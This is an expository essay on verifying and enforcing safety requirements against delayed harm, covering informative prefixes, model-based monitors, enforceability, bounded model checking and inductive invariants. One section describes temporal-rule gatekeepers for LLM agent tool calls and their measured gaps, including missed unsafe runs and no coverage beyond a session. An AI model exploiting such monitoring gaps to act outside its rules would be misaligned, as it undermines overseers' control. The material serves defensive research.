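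People may also not know which state they are in. Bollig treats this as a problem of diagnosis, in which a fault is diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, an observer eventually knows that it has. For an observer who can see harm but neither releases nor remedies, the end of the remedy period is diagnosable, because the observer can infer from harm in year 15 that there was a release and that no remedy came in time. But this is ten years after the diagnosis could have been useful. In one of Bollig's examples, a sign of the fault always appears eventually, but there is no fixed limit on how many steps it takes.

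### Prefixes that are fatal without showing why

A record can also make a violation unavoidable for purely logical reasons that the record doesn't show. In the 1999 conference version of *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced the concept of informative prefixes, which "tell the whole story" of a violation, to distinguish them from such records.

To test whether a record is informative for a formula ψ, write ¬ψ so that "not" applies only to single propositions, and give each year a list of formulas that have to be true from that year on. The list for year 0 contains ¬ψ. The other entries follow these rules:

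- A proposition, or its negation, on a year's list must be true in that year.
- If a ∧ b is on the list, a and b are too. If a ∨ b is on the list, at least one of them is.
- If X a is on the list, a is on the next year's list.
- If a U b is on the list, then either b is on the same list, or a is on the same list and a U b is on the next year's.
- If G a is on the list, a is on the same list and G a is on the next year's.

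The record is informative if the lists can be filled in so that the list for the year after the record ends is empty. For "never harm", ¬ψ is F harm, which is short for "true U harm". In the execution with no remedy, F harm passes from list to list through year 14. In year 15 harm is true, which satisfies F harm, so the list for year 16 can be empty and the sixteen-letter record is informative. An entry of the form G a never leaves the lists, so no finite record can discharge it. (The original definition of an informative record uses a more general operator in place of G.)

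Kupferman and Moshe Vardi use this test to divide safety formulas into three classes.

**Intentionally safe** formulas have only informative bad prefixes. G p is an example, and so is G ¬harm.

**Accidentally safe** formulas have some bad prefixes that are not informative, but every execution that violates the formula has an informative one. One example is G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)). Since q can't be both true and false next year, this is equivalent to G p, and a single year without p is a bad prefix. It is not informative, because the contradiction concerns the year after. Another example is

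G(q ∨ X G p) ∧ G(r ∨ X G ¬p).

In this example, q means "an inspection takes place", r means "the plant files a report" and p means "the plant is closed". The formula requires the plant to stay closed from the year after any missed inspection, and to stay open from the year after any missed report. Once an inspection and a report have both been missed, no future satisfies the formula. The violation becomes visible a year later, because the plant will then be either open or closed, and either state breaks one of the requirements.

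**Pathologically safe** formulas are violated by at least one execution that has no informative bad prefix, however long one waits. The example is

[G(q ∨ F G p) ∧ G(r ∨ F G ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r.

Under the same reading, the formula holds if all inspections or all reports take place. Otherwise, a missing inspection now means that the plant must *eventually* close for good, and a missing report means that it must *eventually* open for good. The plant can't do both, so the formula is equivalent to G q ∨ G r, and a record with one missing inspection and one missing report is fatal. Yet no finite record shows that either requirement has been violated, because the plant can always close or open later.

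Kupferman and Moshe Vardi regard accidentally and pathologically safe formulas as needlessly complicated and don't expect to see them often. They prove that a formula is never pathologically safe if its only temporal operators are G and X and "not" applies only to single propositions. However, a formula can fail to be intentionally safe without containing an obvious contradiction. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "in some year, p was true the year before". Once p has been true, the formula is certain to be satisfied, but the record becomes informative only a year later. The corresponding safety formula for harm would be "no annual review ever finds harm in the previous year", which is a natural way to write a requirement. Harm in year 15 immediately makes a violation certain, but the record becomes informative only in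 year 16.

In these examples the reason for the verdict lies in the formula. With a bad prefix relative to a model, it lies in the model: nothing in the formula G ¬harm explains why five years without a remedy should matter. One can turn the second case into the first by writing the model's rules into the formula. Let R be the conjunction of the two rules that link release, remedy and harm, and consider

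R ∧ G ¬harm.

The record {release}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅ is a bad prefix of this formula, since R now requires harm in year 15 and G ¬harm forbids it. It is not informative, because neither R nor G ¬harm has visibly failed. The execution first becomes informative in year 15, when either harm occurs and violates G ¬harm or its absence violates R. The formula is accidentally safe, with ten years between this bad prefix and the first informative one.

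Adding the clause G(release → F[1,5] remedy) closes the gap, because the record through year 5 now shows when the clause has been violated. The clause follows from the rest of the formula, so it excludes no further executions. Redundancy is a sign of a muddled specification in Kupferman and Moshe Vardi's examples, but here it is useful because it makes the deadline explicit.

By logic alone, the record through year 5 proves that either the rules will fail or harm will occur. The model-based verdict assumes the rules hold and concludes that harm will occur. Kupferman and Gal Vardi recommend explaining to users why a relative bad prefix leads to an error state, for instance with a compact certificate that no acceptable continuation exists. For year 5, the certificate would be the chain of states from U₅ to *Harm*, each with only one successor. An engineer who doubts the verdict can then ask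 whether harm is really unavoidable at U₆ or U₇.

### If the remedy period is three years or eight

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) studies monitors that read an execution as it unfolds and report verdicts, using assumptions about the system. In one example, a property forbids an event b for twenty units of time, and a monitor without assumptions cannot confirm the property until time 20. With the assumption that b never follows an event a within ten units, the monitor can confirm it as early as time 10.

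Their monitors have four verdicts: satisfied, violated, unknown and *out-of-model*. The last means that no execution allowed by the assumption matches the observations, so the assumption needs correcting. The property itself may or may not hold.

Suppose a monitor for "never harm" assumes the release model's five-year remedy period, but the true period is three or eight years. Harm still occurs in year 15 if no remedy comes within the true period.

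| True period | Remedy | Verdict under the five-year model | What happens | Observations contradict the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | year 4 | satisfied, from year 4 | harm | in year 15 |
| 3 years | none | violated, from year 5 | harm | never |
| 8 years | year 7 | violated, from year 5 | no harm | in year 15 |
| 8 years | none | violated, from year 5 | harm | never |

If the true period is three years, the remedy in year 4 comes too late, but the monitor reports that harm will never occur. Nothing contradicts this verdict until year 15, when harm occurs despite a remedy that the model counted as timely, and the verdict changes to out-of-model. Without any remedy, the verdict in year 5 is correct but comes two years after harm became unavoidable.

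If the true period for preventing harm is eight years, people still have three years left when the monitor reports in year 5 that harm is unavoidable. If they believe the report and give up, the harm they could have prevented occurs in year 15, as the model predicted, and the record gives no reason to suspect the model. People can expose the error only by attempting a remedy despite the report, and even then the evidence does not arrive until year 15.

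A monitor with no model makes neither mistake. It reports "unknown" through year 14 and "violated" if harm occurs in year 15, so its reports are always correct but come too late to prevent the harm.

A more cautious model would allow for every remedy period from three to eight years. The conditions are then met at different times. If nature counts as an adversary, no one can guarantee preventing the harm after three years without a remedy, because the true period may have been three years. The harm becomes unavoidable only after eight years. The sensible policy is to apply the remedy by year 3 and, if that fails, to keep trying until year 8. As long as the true period is in the range, the monitor's verdict of "unavoidable" is correct whenever it is given.

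The drawback of the wider model is more uncertainty. After a remedy in year 4, the monitor can report only "unknown" until year 15, even if the true period is five years and the danger is over. Bollig points out that a model may include executions that are impossible in reality, so a verdict about all its executions can mislead. In the release example, the main risk is that harm looks possible when it isn't, which is a less serious mistake than the ones in the table.

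Narrowing the range further requires evidence about the remedy period. According to Cimatti and colleagues, assumptions can come from design models or from data collected in operation. For a harm with a latency of fifteen years, operational data can't include a complete case until fifteen years after the first release, so the first deadlines have to come from design models or experience with similar harms.

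## What a monitor or a gatekeeper can do

A monitor can only watch an execution and report, while a gatekeeper can also block some of a system's actions. Both have to decide from a finite record, so neither can help with a requirement if no finite record is enough to tell whether it has been met or violated. To prevent a violation, a gatekeeper must also be able to block the action that would complete it. This is impossible in the release example, because a violation of "never harm" is completed by the harm itself, which nobody can block.

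### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a temporal logic for monitors with three verdicts instead of two. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) gives the definition in terms of infinite continuations:

- The verdict is *satisfied* if every infinite continuation of the record satisfies the formula, so that the record is a good prefix.
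- The verdict is *violated* if every infinite continuation violates the formula, so that the record is a bad prefix.
- In all other cases the verdict is *inconclusive*.

A monitor may report "satisfied" or "violated" only if that verdict is certain never to change, as *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) notes.

A monitor for "never harm", G ¬harm, reports "inconclusive" until harm occurs and "violated" from then on. It never reports "satisfied", because the property has no good prefixes. A monitor for "a remedy eventually comes", F remedy, reports "inconclusive" until the first remedy and "satisfied" from then on, but never "violated". A monitor for "every release is eventually remedied", G(release → F remedy), always reports "inconclusive".

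*A Counting Semantics* says the main disadvantage of this approach is that the verdict "inconclusive" dominates. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), later work by the same group splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending roughly on whether the record would satisfy the formula if it ended now.

This refinement can mislead when harm is delayed. In year 10 of the execution with no remedy, the verdict on "never harm" is "presumably true" because no harm has occurred yet, even though that requirement is bound to fail. The verdict on "every release is eventually remedied" is "presumably false" because the release still has no remedy, but people can still meet that requirement.

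### Monitorability

Some requirements are not worth monitoring at all. Bollig credits Pnueli and Zaks with the concept of monitorability, which separates these from the rest. In a common form of the definition, a property P is monitorable if

∀u ∈ Σ*: ∃v ∈ Σ*: uv is a good prefix or a bad prefix of P.

A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether the property holds. If a record has no such continuation, the monitor can never reach a verdict, and the operator might as well switch it off. Monitorability has several variants, and Amjad and colleagues arrange those of Pnueli and Zaks and of Bauer and colleagues in a hierarchy.

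Every safety property P is monitorable. If all infinite continuations of a finite record u satisfy P, then u is already a good prefix. If one continuation violates P, it has a bad prefix, which a monitor reading that continuation will eventually reach. The same argument with "good" and "bad" exchanged covers co-safety properties.

"Never harm", "a remedy eventually comes" and "contained until remedied" are therefore all monitorable, although only "never harm" is a safety property. "Every release is eventually remedied" and "harm eventually ceases for good" have neither good nor bad prefixes, so they are not monitorable.

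Monitorability is a weak guarantee, because it requires only that a final verdict remain possible, not that it come in time or at all.

### A verdict in year 5

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to turn a formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine that reads the record letter by letter. Each state is labeled with one of the three verdicts. The machine's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but "never harm" needs only two states, one for "no harm so far" and one for "harm has occurred".

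With a world model, the monitor can follow the state of the surroundings as well. For the release example, an engineer can take the 18 states of the release model and attach a verdict on "never harm" to each:

- *Clear* gets "satisfied", because no harm can follow.
- *Start* and U₀ to U₄ get "inconclusive", because both outcomes are still possible.
- U₅ to U₁₄ and *Harm* get "violated", because harm is unavoidable or has occurred.

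The engineer looks ahead once, using the backward search from the harmful state. The monitor then only has to move from state to state. The table shows when monitors with and without the release model reach a final verdict.

| Execution | Never harm, no model | Never harm, release model | Every release is eventually remedied, no model | Every release is eventually remedied, release model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
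| Timely remedy (year 3) | no final verdict | satisfied, year 3 | no final verdict | satisfied, year 3 |
| No remedy | violated, year 15 | violated, year 5 | no final verdict | no final verdict |
| Late remedy (year 8) | violated, year 15 | violated, year 5 | no final verdict | satisfied, year 8 |
| No release | no final verdict | satisfied, year 0 | no final verdict | satisfied, year 0 |

With the model, a monitor for "never harm" can report a violation ten years earlier. It can also report that the requirement is satisfied, which it could never do without the model. "Every release is eventually remedied" becomes monitorable too, because the model allows a release only in year 0, so a later remedy satisfies the requirement permanently. With the late remedy, however, the monitor reports this requirement as satisfied three years after harm became unavoidable.

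All this assumes that the monitor can see releases and remedies as well as harm.

Even the verdict in year 5 comes too late to prevent the harm, though it leaves ten years to prepare for it. A remedy would work only while the monitor is in U₀ to U₄, when the verdict is still "inconclusive", so an alarm should depend on the monitor's state as well as its verdict. In state Uₙ, 5 − n years remain for a remedy, so in U₃ there are two years left.

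### Enforcement requires a safety property

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, who had written *Defining Liveness* with Alpern, asked which requirements (called policies in the work on enforcement) a gatekeeper can enforce. He considered mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it if the next step would violate the policy. This class includes firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems, but not mechanisms that analyse a program to work out its possible future steps.

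Schneider counts finite executions as complete, because a system can stop or a gatekeeper can stop it. If a gatekeeper of this type can enforce a policy, three conditions hold:

1. The gatekeeper can judge each execution by itself, without comparing it with others.
2. If a finite record violates the policy, every continuation does too. The system might stop at that point, so the gatekeeper can't permit a violation in the hope that later steps will put it right.
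3. Every execution that violates the policy does so after finitely many steps.

Together these conditions make the policy a safety property. One of Schneider's examples, the policy that service must follow payment, is not a safety property. Once a customer pays, a gatekeeper can block everything the seller tries to do next except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop.

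Not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's example is a guarantee that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Each violation has a bad prefix, which ends when the wait exceeds the limit. But a gatekeeper can't prevent the violation by stopping the system, because time keeps passing and the wait continues. If the policy limited execution steps instead of seconds, the gatekeeper could enforce it by halting the system before it exceeded the limit.

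### Controllable and observable actions

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) turns this observation into an exact condition. It divides the actions in Σ into controllable ones, which the gatekeeper can prevent by stopping the system, and a set O of actions that the gatekeeper can only observe. Enforcement must be *sound*, meaning that no execution violates the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that the gatekeeper never stops an execution that complies.

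Their two example policies concern a system with the actions *fail*, *login*, *request*, *deliver* and *tick*. Each tick marks the passing of one unit of time. The gatekeeper can observe ticks and failures but cannot prevent them.

- **No login within 3 ticks of a failure.** This policy is enforceable. After a failure, the gatekeeper blocks every login until enough ticks have passed.
- **Delivery within 3 ticks of a request**, unless the system stops first. This policy is not enforceable. A request followed by three ticks complies with the policy, since delivery could still come, so the gatekeeper has to permit it. If a fourth tick comes next, the policy is violated, but nobody can block a tick.

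Both policies are safety properties. The difference is that a login completes every violation of the login policy, while a tick completes every violation of the delivery policy. Basin and colleagues build this difference into a generalised definition of safety. Let Σ^∞ be the set of all finite and infinite sequences, and let U be the set of traces that can occur, including their finite beginnings. A policy P is a safety property with respect to U and O if

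∀σ ∈ U: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: σᵢ ∉ Σ*·O ∧ ∀τ ∈ Σ^∞: σᵢτ ∉ P ∩ U.

Σ*·O is the set of finite sequences whose last action is only observable. Every violation must therefore have a bad prefix that does *not* end with such an action. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly if it meets this definition, the empty trace complies with it, and a computer can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one. (They assume that a computer can also recognise the finite traces in U.)

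Before anyone builds the gatekeeper, an algorithm can check whether a policy written as a temporal formula is enforceable. This problem is PSPACE-complete for formulas without time limits and EXPSPACE-complete for formulas with them, so adding time limits can raise the memory needed from polynomial to exponential.

### Why "never harm" is not enforceable as it stands

Suppose a gatekeeper sits between the developer and the outside world. It can block the release, but it can't stop time, force or prevent a remedy, or prevent the harm. Basin and colleagues treat a letter made up of propositions as controllable if it contains at least one controllable proposition, so {release} is controllable, while ∅, {remedy} and {harm} are only observable.

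The execution with no remedy violates "never harm", so the definition requires it to have a bad prefix that doesn't end with an only-observable letter. The only candidates are the empty sequence and {release}. Neither is a bad prefix, because both are finite traces without harm and therefore comply. "Never harm" is a safety property in the ordinary sense but not in the generalised one. The gatekeeper can't enforce it, because the gatekeeper would have to permit the fifteen harmless letters for years 0 to 14 and then could not block {harm}.

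Even with a world model, the policy has to explicitly define some finite traces as unacceptable before they contain any harm. Otherwise, even if U contains only the executions of the release model and their finite beginnings, {release} still counts as compliant, and so does the record through year 5, from which harm is certain to follow.

One restatement would reject a finite trace as soon as harm is *unavoidable*. In the execution with no remedy, this happens at the end of year 5. The letter that completes the violation is then ∅, which represents another year without a remedy, and the gatekeeper can't block it. The delivery policy has the same problem, with a delivery in place of the remedy.

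A stricter restatement would reject a finite trace as soon as the gatekeeper can no longer prevent the harm. That happens at the release, because everything afterwards depends on others. The violating trace now ends with {release}, which the gatekeeper can block, so the restated policy, "never release" (G ¬release), is enforceable.

The gatekeeper can rule out harm only by blocking every release. If it permits one, the model allows fourteen empty letters followed by {harm}, and the gatekeeper can't block any of these letters.

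This is a serious drawback, because the gatekeeper also blocks the execution with the timely remedy. If others would have remedied nine out of ten releases in time, it blocks all ten to prevent one harm. Schneider points out that a mechanism for a stronger policy also enforces the weaker one, but may forbid executions that the weaker policy allows, and in the extreme case forbids everything. With respect to "never harm", the policy "never release" is sound because it allows no harmful execution, but it is not transparent because it also blocks harmless ones.

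### Three ways to permit some releases

A gatekeeper can be less restrictive if it controls more. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish four types of action. A gatekeeper can insert or block *controllable* actions, insert but not block *insertable* ones, block but not insert *suppressible* ones, and neither insert nor block *observable* ones. (Basin and colleagues use "controllable" more broadly, for any action the gatekeeper can block.) The release is suppressible, like sending an email, which is one of Khoury and Hallé's examples.

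If the gatekeeper could insert the remedy, it could permit the release and apply the remedy itself if nobody else did. Waiting until year 5 would be best for transparency, since someone else might still act before then. Acting in year 1 would be safer, because an attempt might fail or the gatekeeper might no longer be running by year 5. If the developer can carry out the remedy without help only in years 1 and 2, a gatekeeper that acts through the developer has to act by year 2.

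The gatekeeper can't avoid this commitment by waiting to see how a release turns out. Khoury and Hallé quote earlier work by Ligatti and colleagues, in which a monitor holds back a program's actions until it has verified that they are acceptable. This fails for an email, because the monitor would have to send it, wait for the reply and then undo the sending. Similarly, no one can observe whether the neighbouring country remedies a release that has not happened.

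According to Khoury and Hallé, information gathered in advance about a program's possible executions can also extend what a monitor can enforce. Schneider left open how much power such information adds. For example, if the world model showed that the neighbour always remedies small releases in time, the gatekeeper could permit small releases and block large ones.

The third option is to require evidence *before* the release. Let *secured* be true in a year in which the remedy equipment is in place and whoever operates it is under a binding obligation to act. The policy

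G(release → secured)

is enforceable, because only a release can complete a violation. To rule out harm, the world model needs the additional rule that a secured remedy comes in time:

G((release ∧ secured) → F[1,5] remedy).

The table compares the policies for the original gatekeeper, which can only block releases.

| Policy | Letter that completes a violation | Enforceable | Rules out harm in the release model |
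|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm | {harm} | no | yes |
| Every release is remedied within 5 years | the letter for the fifth year without a remedy | no | yes |
| Never release | {release} | yes | yes |
| No release without a secured remedy | {release}, with *secured* false | yes | only with the additional rule |

The gatekeeper can guarantee that every release has a secured remedy, but the conclusion that the remedy will be carried out depends on the world model. If the operator goes bankrupt in year 2, harm still occurs even though the gatekeeper worked correctly.

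### Gatekeepers for AI agents

Researchers have begun to build gatekeepers of this type for AI agents based on language models. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run software, for instance to issue a refund or read a customer's file. Tool calls are a convenient place for a gatekeeper because the gatekeeper can check each request before the software runs.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C. Its rules have five basic forms:

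- *Before*: a certain call must have come earlier, such as a check of the user's identity before access to an order.
- *After*: a certain call must follow later, such as closing a file that the agent has opened.
- *Seq*: two calls must occur in a given order.
- *Forall* and *Exists*: all calls, or at least one call, of a given tool must meet a condition.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses an automated solver to check whether any continuation satisfies the rules. If none does, the extended record is a bad prefix, and Agent-C makes the model generate another call.

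Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The share of behaviour that conformed to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The perfect score follows from the design, since they prove that any call Agent-C approves keeps the record compliant. The agents also completed more tasks within the rules, which is the more informative result. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

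Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, a system whose rules are ordinary temporal formulas interpreted over finite traces. The formulas can express order ("no refund before a policy check"), permanent prohibitions ("after the money-laundering check, nobody changes the file") and limits on counts ("at most two transfers"). Each rule becomes a small automaton. The system also separates propositions the agent decides from those its environment decides, much as Basin and colleagues separate controllable from observable actions.

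The main experiment used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that were blocked.

| Set-up | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
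| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the rules were only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. These figures depend on how completely the rules cover possible failures. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, ContrAgent caught only about 75% of them, and they attribute the misses to gaps in the rules.

Both systems do well with rules about what must have happened before a call. Rules about what must happen afterwards are harder to enforce, as Schneider's result suggests. Suppose an agent could carry out the release and a rule required a remedy later. Agent-C would permit the release because a compliant continuation exists. If the agent then stopped without a remedy, the run would end in an error state, but the release would already have happened. ContrAgent would treat the remedy as pending and remind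 the agent of it at the end of the session. If the agent still did nothing, the verdict would change to "fail".

Neither system's rules extend past the session. Kamath and colleagues require every trace to end, and Xiao and colleagues make all verdicts final when the session ends. ContrAgent has a proposition for the time elapsed since an event, but Xiao and colleagues keep it outside their formal model. The system also evaluates its propositions only when an event occurs, so it would miss a deadline that passes without one. The median task in their main experiment took about two seconds without supervision, compared with five years for the remedy and fifteen for the harm.

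Supervision across sessions would need a lasting record of past actions and permissions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) lists checks across long-running sessions as future work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 72 of 435 works deal with what an agent is authorised to do. A rule such as "no release without a secured remedy" avoids much of this difficulty, because the gatekeeper can check it in full at the time of the call.

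## Proving "never" over a world model

Without a world model, a monitor can never confirm "never harm", G ¬harm, because harm could follow any finite record. A verifier may still be able to prove the same requirement before release, because it works from the rules that generate all of a model's executions rather than from one execution observed year by year. A few rules can determine what happens in infinitely many years, just as a short proof shows that no even number above 2 is prime without checking each one.

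### Searching for a harmful state

A finite model violates "never harm" exactly when a harmful state is reachable, meaning that some sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes the standard search for such a state. The search starts with the initial states, and each round adds every new state that is one step away from those already found. It ends when it finds a harmful state or when a round adds nothing. It must end because the model has only finitely many states.

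In the release model, the search can begin at the end of year 0, in U₀ if there has been a release and in *Clear* if not. Depth k then covers everything up to the end of year k. Once the model is in *Harm* or *Clear*, it stays there.

In a repaired version of the model, someone remedies every release in time. If nobody has acted by the end of year 4, a remedy is certain to come in year 5. The only change is that U₄ now leads only to *Clear*. U₅ to U₁₄ and *Harm* remain in the model with their old transitions, but no step now leads into U₅.

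| Depth | New states in the original model | New states in the repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | U₀, *Clear* | U₀, *Clear* |
| 1 to 4 | U₁ to U₄, one per round | U₁ to U₄, one per round |
| 5 | U₅ | none, so the search ends |
| 6 to 14 | U₆ to U₁₄, one per round | – |
| 15 | *Harm*, so the search ends | – |

In the original model, a search finds the harm only when it reaches depth 15. In the repaired model, the search ends after five rounds, and its result holds for all time. Every step from the six states U₀ through U₄ and *Clear* leads to one of those six, so no execution can leave them and reach *Harm*.

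Some safety properties, such as "every release is remedied within 5 years", concern a sequence of years rather than a single bad state. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi reduce checking such properties to the same search. They combine the model with an automaton that reads the execution and enters a special state when it recognises a bad prefix, then check whether the combination can reach that state. The automaton needs to recognise at least one bad prefix in each violating execution, but not all of them.

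To check a liveness property, the verifier has to look for loops. Biere and colleagues explain that the simplest counterexample is a path to a loop that avoids the desired state, since following the loop forever gives an infinite execution that never reaches that state. The original release model has such a path, which runs from U₀ to *Harm* and stays there, with no remedy in any year. No finite record could refute the requirement that "every release is eventually remedied", but this path does because it is a finite description of an infinite execution.

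### Bounded model checking and the completeness threshold

Bounded model checking looks for violations only up to a chosen depth k. A program translates the question into one formula of propositional logic:

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Harm(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Harm(sₖ)).

Init(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state, and T(s, s′) means that the model allows a step from s to s′. The formula therefore describes an execution of k steps in which harm occurs at some point. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a propositional formula true, either finds such an execution or proves that none exists. For the original release model, the formula has no solution at k = 14, but at k = 15 the solution is U₀, U₁, …, U₁₄, *Harm*.

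The result at depth 14 is a correct proof that no harm occurs through year 14. To get from there to "never", one needs to know that any violation would have shown up by that depth. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, define a completeness threshold of a model M and a requirement φ as any number CT for which

no violation of φ within CT steps ⇒ M has the property φ.

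For "never harm" in the original model, 15 and every larger number are completeness thresholds. A depth of 14 is too shallow, because a check to that depth finds no violation even though the model has one. By definition, a bounded check that finds no violation proves "never" only if its depth is at or beyond a completeness threshold.

The smallest threshold is not much use, because one has to know the answer to find it. Clarke and colleagues point out that it is 0 if the model has the property, and otherwise equals the length of the shortest counterexample. Verifiers therefore use larger numbers that depend only on the shape of the model:

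- The number of states minus one is always enough, because a shortest path never visits a state twice. For the 18 states of the release model, this gives 17.
- The *reachability diameter* is the smallest number of steps within which every reachable state can be reached. It is 15 in the original model and 4 in the repaired one.
- The *recurrence diameter* is the length of the longest path from an initial state that never repeats a state. It is again 15 in the original model, but 5 in the repaired one, where the path U₀, …, U₄, *Clear* takes five steps to get to a state that was available at the start.

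A SAT solver can compute the recurrence diameter more easily than the reachability diameter, but the result can be far larger than necessary. If each of 1,000 states led directly to every other, the reachability diameter would be 1 and the recurrence diameter would be 999.

For the original release model, the reachability diameter equals the latency, so with yearly steps a harm that comes after 10,000 years needs a check to depth 10,000. Switching from yearly to daily steps moves the fifteen-year harm from depth 15 to about 5,500. Biere and colleagues reported in 2003 that bounded checks of typical hardware designs seldom got beyond 80 steps in a reasonable time. Their deepest example, a check of the memory system of a Compaq microprocessor, went to 144 steps and took about three hours. Solvers have improved since then, but the dependence on depth is inherent in the method. Biere and colleagues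 present bounded checking mainly as a way to find errors, and write that in most realistic cases it cannot prove their absence.

### Inductive invariants

One can avoid the dependence on depth by proving something about a single step. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step leaves. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, call it safe if it also contains no bad state. With harm as the bad state, a set Inv has to meet three conditions:

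1. Init(s) → Inv(s)
2. Inv(s) ∧ T(s, s′) → Inv(s′)
3. Inv(s) → ¬Harm(s)

If all three hold, harm never occurs. The execution starts in Inv, each step keeps it there, and nothing in Inv is harmful.

For the repaired model, let Inv consist of U₀ to U₄ and *Clear*. In every state in Inv, either harm is no longer possible or at most four years have passed since the release. The initial states U₀ and *Clear* are both in Inv. Each of U₀ to U₃ leads either to the next state in the count or to *Clear*. U₄ leads only to *Clear*, and *Clear* leads only to itself. *Harm* is not in Inv, so the model never reaches *Harm*.

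"There is no harm now" is also true in every reachable state of the repaired model, but it isn't an inductive invariant. U₁₄ contains no harm but leads to *Harm*, which violates condition 2. No execution of the repaired model reaches U₁₄, but that doesn't follow from "there is no harm now". The proof needs a stronger statement, in this case one about the remedy.

This is why the length of the proof doesn't depend on the latency. If the harm came after 10,000 years instead of fifteen, the model would have thousands more states after U₁₄, but none of them would appear in the proof, which would stay the same word for word. The same is true if the latency has no known upper limit. The proof does depend on a remedy always coming by year 5. In the original model a remedy doesn't always come, and no set can meet all three conditions, because any set that contains U₀ and that no step leaves must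 also contain *Harm*.

Finding a suitable invariant can be hard, and a method called k-induction sometimes makes it unnecessary. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, set out versions of it. In the form that Gurfinkel and Ivrii give, a statement is k-inductive if

- it is true in all states that the model can reach in up to k steps, and
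- whenever it is true in k states in a row, it is true in the next state as well.

With k = 1, the second condition is ordinary induction. A larger k allows the proof to use more of the past.

In the repaired model, "there is no harm now" is not 10-inductive, because U₅ to U₁₄ are ten harmless states in a row, followed by *Harm*. It is 11-inductive, because eleven harmless states in a row followed by *Harm* would need a state before U₅, and the repaired model has none. For a latency of d years, where d is greater than 5, the required k is d − 4. So k-induction saves the verifier from having to think about the remedy, but the proof gets longer as the latency increases.

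The method can also fail outright. If the substance could lie dormant in U₁₀ for any number of years before the count continued, a run of any length could stay in U₁₀ and then end in *Harm*, so "there is no harm now" would not be k-inductive for any k. Sheeran and colleagues solve this by considering only runs that never repeat a state. With this restriction, 11 is enough again, and in any finite model every true statement of this type is k-inductive for some k. The restriction takes a lot of computation for long runs, because the solver has to compare each state with every other state in the run.

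Gurfinkel and Ivrii's algorithm converts a successful k-induction into an ordinary inductive invariant. On the repaired model, it could work backwards from *Harm* and exclude U₁₄, U₁₃ and so on down to U₅, which no state leads to. The remaining states are those in Inv, plus the unused state *Start*. Someone who knows how the remedy works could have written down this set immediately.

Quantities such as temperatures and concentrations change continuously, so there is no next state to check. The counterpart of an inductive invariant is a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that is at most 0 in every initial state, greater than 0 in every harmful state, and decreasing wherever it equals 0. No trajectory can go from an initial state to a harmful one, because B would have to rise through 0, where it is decreasing. Suppose the concentration x of a pollutant changes at the rate dx/dt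 = 1 − x, starts at 1 or less, and does harm at 2 or more. Then B(x) = x − 1.5 is a barrier certificate, because at x = 1.5 the concentration falls at a rate of 0.5. The proof does not require solving the equation or choosing a time horizon.

### The Boeing 787's generator control units

The Boeing 787 had a software defect that took effect only after 248 days of continuous power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in a Federal Register directive (2015) that a counter inside each generator control unit overflows at that point, and the unit goes into failsafe mode. If the four main units started up at the same time, they all enter this mode together, and the aircraft loses all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA warned that this could lead to loss of control. Laboratory tests had revealed the defect.

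The number 248 suggests what type of counter it was. A signed 32-bit counter can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, which is 2,147,483,647. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after

2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds ≈ 248.6 days.

This is an inference, because the FAA gave neither the counter's size nor its unit. An unsigned 32-bit counter counting in units of five milliseconds would overflow after exactly the same time.

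If engineers had tested a unit of this type for 200 days, the counter would have reached 1,728,000,000, about 80% of its range, and the unit would have performed exactly like one without the defect. A bounded model check that started from power-up would need a depth of more than two billion steps to find the overflow. According to Clarke and colleagues, counters are the main reason hardware circuits have extremely long paths without a repeated state.

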